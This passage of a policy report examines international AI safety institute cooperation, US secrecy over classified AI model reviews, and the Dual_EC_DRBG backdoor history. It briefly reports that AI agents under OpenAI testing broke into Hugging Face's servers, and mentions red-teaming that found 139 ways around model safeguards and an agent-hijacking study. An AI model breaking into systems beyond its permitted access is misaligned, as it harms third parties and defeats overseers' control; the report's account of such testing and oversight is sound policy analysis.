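The members also listed five open questions: whether evaluations need a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what to prioritise when money is short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of just models.

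More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who run existing benchmarks. Much of its advice would have helped in the joint exercises. The paper recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, which could have alerted Singapore to its low maths result, and checking AI judges against human decisions on a representative sample.

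The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final test. On a small benchmark, this split makes the final result imprecise. Only ten to fifteen of the bank's fifty attack tasks would remain for the final test. If the model failed all of them, the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 31% with ten tasks or 22% with fifteen, compared with about 7% with all fifty. The evaluators would do better to adjust their prompts on other, similar tasks and keep all fifty for the final test.

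The guidance leaves out agents and red teaming, although the third exercise was about agents. It also gives no specific advice on testing in several languages, despite the second exercise and the principle agreed in February. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will focus particularly on agents next.

In Seoul, individual members offered answers to three of the open questions. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first what result would change someone's decision, and to begin with a cheap test. Canada's argued for openness about aims and methods, except for material such as chemical and biological test questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing a product with its real filters, tools and memory.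 Where no accepted pass mark exists, it suggests listing failures that are never tolerable and comparing everything else with human performance or an earlier version. The paper acknowledges that results from such tailored tests are hard to compare between products, the problem the network set out to solve.

So far, most of these ideas have moved from national documents into the network's guidance. The guidance builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and refers evaluators to British advice on getting the best performance from a model and to Singapore's national Starter Kit for testing applications. It also notes that the EU's code of practice already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. NIST said that the February principles reflected many of its own centre's efforts.

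No ISO/IEC standard appears to include the network's practices yet. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI came out in November 2025, before the network had published its principles, and the main text of the July guidance cites no ISO/IEC document. The planned part 8, on systems that answer written prompts with text, would be the most natural place for the practices. Buyers can write them into contracts in the meantime, but the guidance has not gone through a formal vote or public enquiry.

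### Did cooperation outlast the politics?

Some doubted early on that the network would last. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) asked whether political change in Washington and London would hold it back. The politics did change, and the summit series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris, but the network presented its second exercise there, with contributions from both countries.

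The meetings continued after that, and the American centre hosted the San Diego meeting under the Trump administration. Members also worked together in smaller groups. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). Britain signed a partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026, issued a joint statement with Germany in June and tested Kimi K3 with the Americans in July.

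This is good evidence that the institutes kept talking and testing, but weaker evidence that politics didn't affect them. The United States led the first exercise, contributed to part of the second and was absent from the third, although the other members used its version of Cybench. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the agency takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports private fears among experts and policymakers in Ottawa that the United States isn't a good-faith actor on AI safety, and calls for a coalition that Canada might lead.

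The members also avoided the subjects most likely to divide them. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published before the launch, urged them to seek agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do about dangerous capabilities. The network has instead published advice on running benchmarks. Governments can agree on technical details, such as whether a maths test should accept "$18.00" as an answer, even when they disagree about how to regulate AI.

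The joint exercises required little trust, because most of the models were open-weight and many of the tests were public. Sharing is much harder when an institute has early access to an unreleased model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Both institutes work in countries with frontier developers, who may not want ten governments to see their unreleased models. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could also be dangerous in itself. Two members may exchange such material, as Britain and the United States agreed to do in 2024, but the others can't easily check their conclusions.

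China is the most important country missing from the network. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and the British and American institutes test them regularly, but no Chinese institute helps to design the network's methods or can challenge a result as a member. Adding China would make it harder to exchange security findings, and the American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes an invitation unlikely. The security concern applies much less to basic methods, such as how to extract an answer or report a margin of error.

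India isn't a member either, although it hosted the February 2026 summit where the network planned to meet, and network members have tested models in Hindi and Telugu. Both India and China take part in ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee. If the network proposed its methods there, Chinese and Indian experts could object to, improve and vote on them, though the process usually takes about three years.

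## Who decides whether US test results are published

The network published an account of each of its joint exercises, but NIST did not publish one for a red-teaming exercise it ran in October 2024, a month before the network first met. About 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make several AI systems misbehave. The company Humane Intelligence helped NIST run the exercise, which was part of NIST's ARIA programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

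In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant says that the group wrote a report on the weaknesses and the attacks it had used, but that the report was never published. The participant hints at the reason by pointing to the date, January 2025, but doesn't state it. Wired reported the story in August 2025, citing anonymous sources who said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If the sources are right, people at NIST acted on a guess about what the new administration would want, without needing an order from it.

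The report would have been useful to anyone who writes test methods. The teams had worked with NIST's own guidance on generative AI and, according to Wired, found shortcomings in it. NIST held back this report but published results from another part of the ARIA programme. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for testing in scenarios such as meal planning.

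### May and June 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced CAISI's newest testing agreements and described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The web page with the announcement was gone by the afternoon of 11 May. Rozen reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately answer questions about the removal, and the reason remains unknown.

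Deleting an announcement doesn't cancel the agreement it describes, and developers were evidently still giving the government unreleased models. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini doesn't name the agency that received it.

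President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

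Nobody has published the instruction, so its scope is uncertain. It may have covered every model or only American ones. It may also have applied to guidance on test methods, though the Journal mentions only reports on model reviews.

The Journal also described a disagreement within the administration, citing people familiar with the matter who said some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Anonymous accounts like these often come from one side of a dispute. The public documents do show that the centre's role shrank, because the order put other agencies in charge of reviewing the most capable models four weeks after NIST had called the centre industry's main contact. They don't show that rivalry was the reason. In October the centre wrote its incident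 guidance with two of those agencies, so they could evidently still work together.

### What the executive order says

The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3, the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). The order doesn't mention CAISI.

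The departments had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the Director of NSA then determines which models are covered, after consulting a different list of officials that does not include NIST. NIST can therefore advise on how to build the test, but the order gives it no part in the determination.

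The order doesn't make entirely clear what the NSA director determines. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to where the threshold lies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also letting the director decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, interprets it as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Federation's reading seems the most practical, since somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else. Budd's reading has less support in the text, which says only that agencies should share assessments "as appropriate", but the director may well have that power in practice because the process is classified.

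The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give it access to the model, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The partners are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government can get a model up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, which may come much earlier than the public release. Press reports usually count the 30 days from the public release instead. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public.

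The order also makes this access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer's secrets while officials hold the model. Section 3 neither requires nor prohibits publishing test results. If the Journal's sources are right, the instruction to CAISI was a separate decision that officials made while carrying out the order.

Publication had never been a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI could publish if neither its superiors nor the developer objected, but outsiders had no right to a report.

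The order covers only cyber capabilities. According to the Journal, officials also worried that AI could help with biological weapons, but section 3 does not make tests for that risk classified.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. It had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

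A developer considering refusing a voluntary review now has to take that episode into account. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the result "soft compliance", in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Her remark appears in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would make the pressure explicit by requiring an NSA review and imposing penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

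### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework had been completed by the 1 August deadline, but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes the official as saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

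What the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. In Axios' *Scoop*, several unnamed sources say that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It apparently gives no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. The sources also described some of the procedure:

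- A developer keeps the model in a high-security environment during the review and limits its own employees' access.
- It keeps detailed logs of who uses the model.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Officials prefer models that are close to release over early versions.

Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to open-weight models. Axios reported that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The two outlets may have shared sources, so their agreement is not full confirmation, but nobody has publicly contradicted them.

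The exemption has a practical basis, because a review can't stop a model from spreading once people have downloaded it, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to give the NSA its unreleased model. But an American developer could still offer an open-weight model for review before release. The exemption gives up this review when it would be most useful, as the last chance to prevent harm.

### Is the framework still unclassified?

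In August the framework seemed to be unclassified, because the order calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified and the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, therefore requested the text from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for the participants and the legal authority, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold.

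The agencies were slow to reply. Cairncross's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The group sued on 1 September. By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages with nearly everything redacted. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

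The two sides then narrowed the request to four categories of record. On 30 October the government answered that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, summarises the letter and the index that came with it:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
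|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberations and similar privileges |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and similar privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity statute; confidential commercial information |

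The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the framework can no longer safely be called unclassified. The official may have been wrong in August, or someone may have classified the document later. Perhaps only some passages are classified, but the government says it can't reasonably separate any part for release.

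The government's position can be challenged on several points. Officials showed the framework to a large group of companies in August, although classified information may go only to people with clearance. The attendees may all have had clearance, but no report mentions that requirement. The exemption for deliberations mainly protects advice that officials receive before they make a decision, whereas this document was complete and outsiders had read it. The cybersecurity statute protects information that companies share about threats, which fits the messages about trusted partners better than rules the government wrote itself. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

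Despite the refusal, the index shows that the government was clearing named partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. CNBC reported the next day that OpenAI was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request, so the first messages may well concern OpenAI. The messages continued until at least 17 September. Officials are therefore already making decisions under a review whose rules the public can't read.

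### Reasons and objections

Officials have given few reasons in public. When the Journal asked about CAISI, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why CAISI should stop publishing. The Journal's sources linked the instruction to worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

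The letter of 30 October gives more detailed reasons. The government says that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, and that it derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. The second reason is fairly persuasive for the names. A public list would show a foreign intelligence service which companies hold a powerful unreleased model. It is less persuasive for the criteria for choosing partners, which the government could publish without identifying any of them.

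The critics object to different things being withheld, and Budd (2026) was concerned with test results. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, he supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help the whole research field, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His argument is strongest for Chinese models, and CAISI published another report on a Chinese model three weeks after the letter. It is not known whether the letter made any difference.

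A coalition of more than two dozen groups asked the White House to release the framework itself, including organisations that seldom agree, such as Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. The government has still released nothing that would meet even this limited request. Five Democratic senators had also written to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it uses to evaluate models.

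Researchers who test models have a more practical complaint, which is that they can't find out what the government's review covers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident in late August, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that without knowing whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure, these evaluators may repeat its work or leave a gap that they assume it has covered. Even a list of the subjects covered would help, without revealing any test questions.

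The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the benchmark should be classified but wants someone outside the NSA to check it. Under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so an error may go unnoticed. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which is a reasonable role for a measurement agency and resembles accreditation. The public would still have to trust the results without being able to check them.

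Companies have said more about predictability than about publishing results. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the Journal's report appeared. Axios found that developers wanted to know early whether a model would be covered, because a month-long review affects the release date. The largest developers have been able to read and comment on the framework. Smaller and open-source companies have mostly been left out of the discussions, Gold reports, so they would have to plan around rules they haven't seen. That may explain why the loudest objections have come from outside the leading companies.

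### What the centre published before and after

The centre's publication record is a better guide to the effect of the June instruction than the anonymous accounts. The table below lists its main publications on particular models and test methods, mostly taken from NIST's website in early December 2026.

| Date | Subject | Origin of model | Weights | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Closed | Pre-deployment evaluation with UK AISI |
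| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | US | Closed | Pre-deployment evaluation with UK AISI |
| January 2025 | Hijacking of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Closed | Technical article |
| September 2025 | Security work with OpenAI and Anthropic | US | Closed | Short account |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | Open | Full evaluation |
| Late 2025 to March 2026 | Cheating, benchmarks, statistics, monitoring | Not about one model | – | Studies and guidance |
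| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Evaluation |
| 5 May 2026 | Agreements with three developers | US | – | Announcement, later removed |
| **9 June 2026** | **Journal reports the instruction to pause** | | | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Open | Full assessment |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Open, planned for 27 July | Preliminary assessment with UK AISI |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Open | Assessment |
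| October 2026 | Incidents in training and evaluation | Not about one model | – | Guidance with NSA and CISA |
| 24 November 2026 | Uplift studies | Not about one model | – | Draft guidance |

All three model reports after June are about Chinese open-weight models. This appears to fit the framework, because if officials review closed American models in secret and exempt open ones, the centre can publish only on the open ones.

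The dates don't support that explanation, at least as the main one, because the pattern began well before the executive order. The two model evaluations before June, in September 2025 and May 2026, were also about Chinese open-weight models. The last full evaluation of an American model in the table dates from December 2024, almost 18 months before the instruction. A more likely cause is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The framework is dated 31 July 2026, so it can't have governed the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, though officials may have been following a draft.

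It is also unclear whether the models' origin or their openness matters more, because every Chinese model in the table is open-weight and every American one is closed. A report on an American open-weight model would suggest that openness matters more, while a report on a Chinese model that stayed closed would suggest that origin does. Kimi K3 comes closest to the second case, because the centre published its results before the planned release of the weights. But it is weak evidence, since everyone expected the weights to become public. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but they were public by the time the centre's assessment appeared.

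The centre published two model evaluations in the year before the June instruction and three in the hundred days after it. Chinese developers were releasing strong models quickly that summer, which probably explains the increase. The centre appears to have published no report on a named model between mid-September and early December, but seven months passed between the two DeepSeek reports, so an eleven-week gap is weak evidence that publication slowed.

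The reports are still detailed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and includes appendices on its methods. CAISI found that the American models closest to GLM-5.2 were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had both been on sale for months. So readers can still learn from CAISI how older American models perform, but not what it found in a new one before release.

### What stopped and what became less visible

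If there was a general pause on model reports, it was short. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story and two weeks before the framework's deadline. Officials may have lifted the pause early, approved this report as an exception, or never meant to include Chinese models. The table fits all three explanations, and only the text of the instruction could show which is correct.

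Full reports on American models stopped at the end of 2024, before the June instruction. The instruction may have prevented their return, but showing this would require a report that CAISI had finished and planned to publish, like the one participants produced for the 2024 exercise. No such report has become public.

Other work appears to be continuing, but with less public information about it. The agreements with developers seem to remain in force, although the announcement is gone. The evaluations also seem to be continuing, though most were already not public before the executive order. The centre could publish a new total of evaluations every year without naming a model or describing a weakness, which would at least show outsiders whether testing had continued.

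The public still gets some information about American models from Britain, because UK AISI publishes its own evaluations, but this source may not last. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that it was not known whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI reported results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, after the framework was complete, so there was evidently no complete ban by then. A restriction on unreleased models could still exist without anyone outside the review knowing.

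The executive order's most lasting effect may be on who is allowed to discuss test results. NIST's 2024 red-teaming report was unpublished but not classified, so a participant could blog about it and journalists could learn how many weaknesses the teams had found. An official who disclosed a classified assessment of a covered model could go to prison.

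## What publication and secrecy each protect

A government that tests an AI model can reveal one part of the work and keep another part secret. An agency that gives a new model the fifty attack tasks from the opening example could announce that the test took place, describe its method, release the tasks, report the score, or explain what it decided as a result. It could also tell some people and not others. A developer needs to know about a flaw it can fix, while a senator may only need to know whether officials treat all developers alike.

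### What each disclosure does

| What the agency discloses | What it helps | What it risks | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Buyers learn which models an agency has examined, and outsiders can see that testing continues | It may reveal an unreleased model, and customers may mistake a test for approval | Buyers, the public |
| The method | Researchers can find mistakes, and small developers can run the test themselves | Developers can tune a model to the test, and attackers may learn what it misses | Researchers, developers, allies |
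| The test items | Reviewers can check the answer key and notice what the tasks leave out | Attackers may copy the tasks, and answers may end up in training data | A few trusted reviewers |
| The scores | The developer can fix flaws, and others can prepare for what the model can do | Attackers learn which model to use | The developer first, then other agencies, allies and buyers |
| The decision and its reasons | Developers can plan or object, and legislators can check for favouritism | Developers can aim just below a known limit, and the reasons may contain trade secrets | The affected developer, legislators, the public |

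The American review of covered frontier models withholds even some of the information in the first row. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. By contrast, the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 named the model and gave its scores and much of the method.

The risks of publishing also depend on timing. A report on a way to hijack an agent is dangerous to publish until the developer fixes the flaw, after which it is useful to other developers.

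### The case for secrecy

The most obvious argument for secrecy is that a detailed test of attacking skill can help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* warns that such a test could guide people who want to evaluate or improve their own systems. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the classified review but accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Both points are plausible, though neither article cites an attacker who used a published benchmark in this way.

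The danger of publishing a benchmark depends on what its tasks contain. A task built around an unpatched flaw is close to a weapon. ExploitBench, the public benchmark that the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3, consists of known vulnerabilities, which are less useful to an attacker once users have updated their browsers. A benchmark on a dangerous subject can still be public. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks produced through a partnership with the NIST centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

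A second argument is that published questions leak into training data, so later models can remember answers instead of working them out. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are some evidence of this. It came much closer to the American models on famous public tests than on CAISI's private one, though the private test may also have required different skills. A cleaner experiment would be to write two equally hard sets of tasks and publish only one. If older models score 40% on both, and newer ones score 70% on the published set and 55% on the secret set, then about 15 points of the apparent progress probably come from exposure.

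Developers may also share more if they expect confidentiality. The UK government's assurance roadmap found that companies often withhold information from auditors because they fear losing trade secrets. But UK AISI publishes evaluations of named American models and still gets access to new ones. Developers may care more about seeing a report early enough to fix what it describes than about keeping it secret permanently. Nobody has compared what the same developer hands over with and without a promise of secrecy.

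The last of the four arguments is political and has the least evidence behind it. It is that a testing unit may make fewer enemies and last longer if it never embarrasses a company or a minister. If Wired's sources are right, NIST staff reasoned roughly like this when they held back the 2024 red-teaming report. The unit did survive, but there are other good explanations, including the security agencies' demand for its tests. Secrecy has also provoked opposition, including a lawsuit and a joint letter by groups on the left and right.

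### The case for publication

The best-supported argument for publication is that outsiders find errors. Users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that agents could look up future fixes, and Princeton's researchers found wrong answers in the grading of τ-bench. However, people can find some errors without publication. Singapore's low maths score in the first joint exercise rose by six points after three government teams showed one another their logs. This required only a small group of competent people who could look at the details and had a different method.

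Involving more people helps when nobody knows what to look for. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes red-teaming competitions, in which participants develop new attacks on AI models and their defences, as a unique way to assess security. A fixed team of officials would probably run out of ideas sooner.

Publication also lets others repeat a test. In June 2026 James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a comment on the executive order that a classified process is unusual, because evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish methods and results, even for cyber risks. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of the usual practice, and outsiders can partly repeat it.

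Buyers and small developers have a more practical interest in publication. Campus Technology points out that a customer who hears that a model has been through government review can't find out which tests officials ran, what counted as a pass or how models compare. Smaller companies also have fewer resources for dealing with a classified process. Senator Budd's claim that the DeepSeek reports helped American businesses may be true, but showing it would require data on purchases before and after the reports.

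Finally, publication lets people hold officials to account. Hickok objects that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect, since a criminal gains little from reading a drug trial. But Hickok also predicted that freedom of information requests wouldn't work, and the refusal that The Information reported supports that prediction so far.

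Publishing the threshold for a covered model lets companies challenge officials who misapply it. If the threshold is 20 of 50 tasks, a company whose model completes 18 can object when officials treat the model as covered. With a secret threshold, officials could lower the number to 15 for a company they dislike, and nobody outside would know. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find any.

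### Dual_EC_DRBG

The AI reviews are too new to show whether this kind of secrecy does harm. In an older case involving NIST and the NSA, the NSA kept a technical choice secret, and much of the story later became public.

Encryption depends on secret random numbers. A computer usually collects a small amount of real randomness, such as tiny variations in its hardware, and stretches it into a long stream with an algorithm called a random-number generator. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the encryption keys and read the messages. In June 2006, NIST published four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, in Special Publication 800-90.

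The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can add points on such a curve, so they can also multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. Each step produces an output and a new secret number:

output = x(*s* × *Q*)

new *s* = x(*s* × *P*)

Here x( ) means the first coordinate of the point. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s* × *Q* to *s*, so the output seems safe to reveal. But suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person can recover the point *s* × *Q* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

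*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

This gives the next secret number, and with it every later output.

The trick is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Let *Q* be 5 and *P* be 15, so that *d* is 3. If the secret number is 7, the output is 35 and the next secret number is 105. Someone who sees 35 and knows *d* can calculate 3 × 35 = 105 without learning the 7. Anyone can find *d* here by dividing 15 by 5, but this division is impractical on the curve, so only someone who chose the points with *d* in mind would know *d*. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

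### Who knew, and when

The NSA had supplied the points. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) found no document from the time that publicly named the agency as the generator's source. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. The NSA had rejected a safer way of generating *Q*, and Johnson was not allowed to discuss that idea in public. Anyone with the private key could open the back door. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that the significance of this hadn't been clear at the time.

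Outside researchers objected to the generator before publication, but not over the back door, which nobody had yet described in public. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output was noticeably biased, and in May two researchers in Eindhoven called it insecure. The obvious remedy, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door. NIST had set a deadline of 1 February for comments. It acted on some that came later, but published the generator without fixing the bias.

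NIST (2013) acknowledged that how to generate the points had come up as an issue during development, and said it had responded by adding instructions for making new ones. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that the document containing those instructions advised against using them, and that products needing federal certification had to use the NSA's points, so a company selling to the government couldn't use this safeguard.

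In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door in a short talk at a cryptography conference. NIST kept the generator, writing that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, although most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it. RSA Security had made it the default in one of its products, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so.

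On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. Within days, and six years after the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG became public, NIST advised people to stop using it. NIST removed it from the draft guidance in April 2014, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version without it.

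Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers showed that the back door was usable in practice. They replaced the points in several products with their own, for which they knew *d*, and attacked encrypted web connections. With 16 processors, they broke one version of RSA's product in under three seconds and another in about an hour. Others may have exploited the weakness, which the NSA had apparently built for its own use. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, cite a Bloomberg report that in 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the points in network equipment made by the American company Juniper.

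### NIST's reforms

NIST asked for an outside review, and seven experts from universities, companies and standards work each wrote a report for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommended that NIST hire more specialists, work more openly and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. The last recommendation depends on the first, because an agency with too few experts can't tell when the advice is bad. NIST had four cryptographers when it approved the generator, and more than three times as many by 2019.

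NIST (2015) replied with a list of changes:

- It would disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented this.
- It would keep better records and let people appeal if it failed to follow its own process.
- It would spend an extra $6 million on cryptography and related security work.
- It would revise its formal agreement with the NSA.

Kostyuk and Landau add that NIST decided to accept proposed contributions to standards only in writing, and to name the NSA as the designer of anything the NSA helped to develop. They conclude that NIST largely regained cryptographers' trust. When NIST asked for algorithms that could resist future quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Bernstein remained sceptical and suspected that NIST and the NSA still communicated privately.

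NIST had also earned goodwill earlier by choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard, now used worldwide, through an open competition with 15 entries. Researchers attacked one another's designs in public, and the winning design came from two Belgians.

### How far the comparison holds

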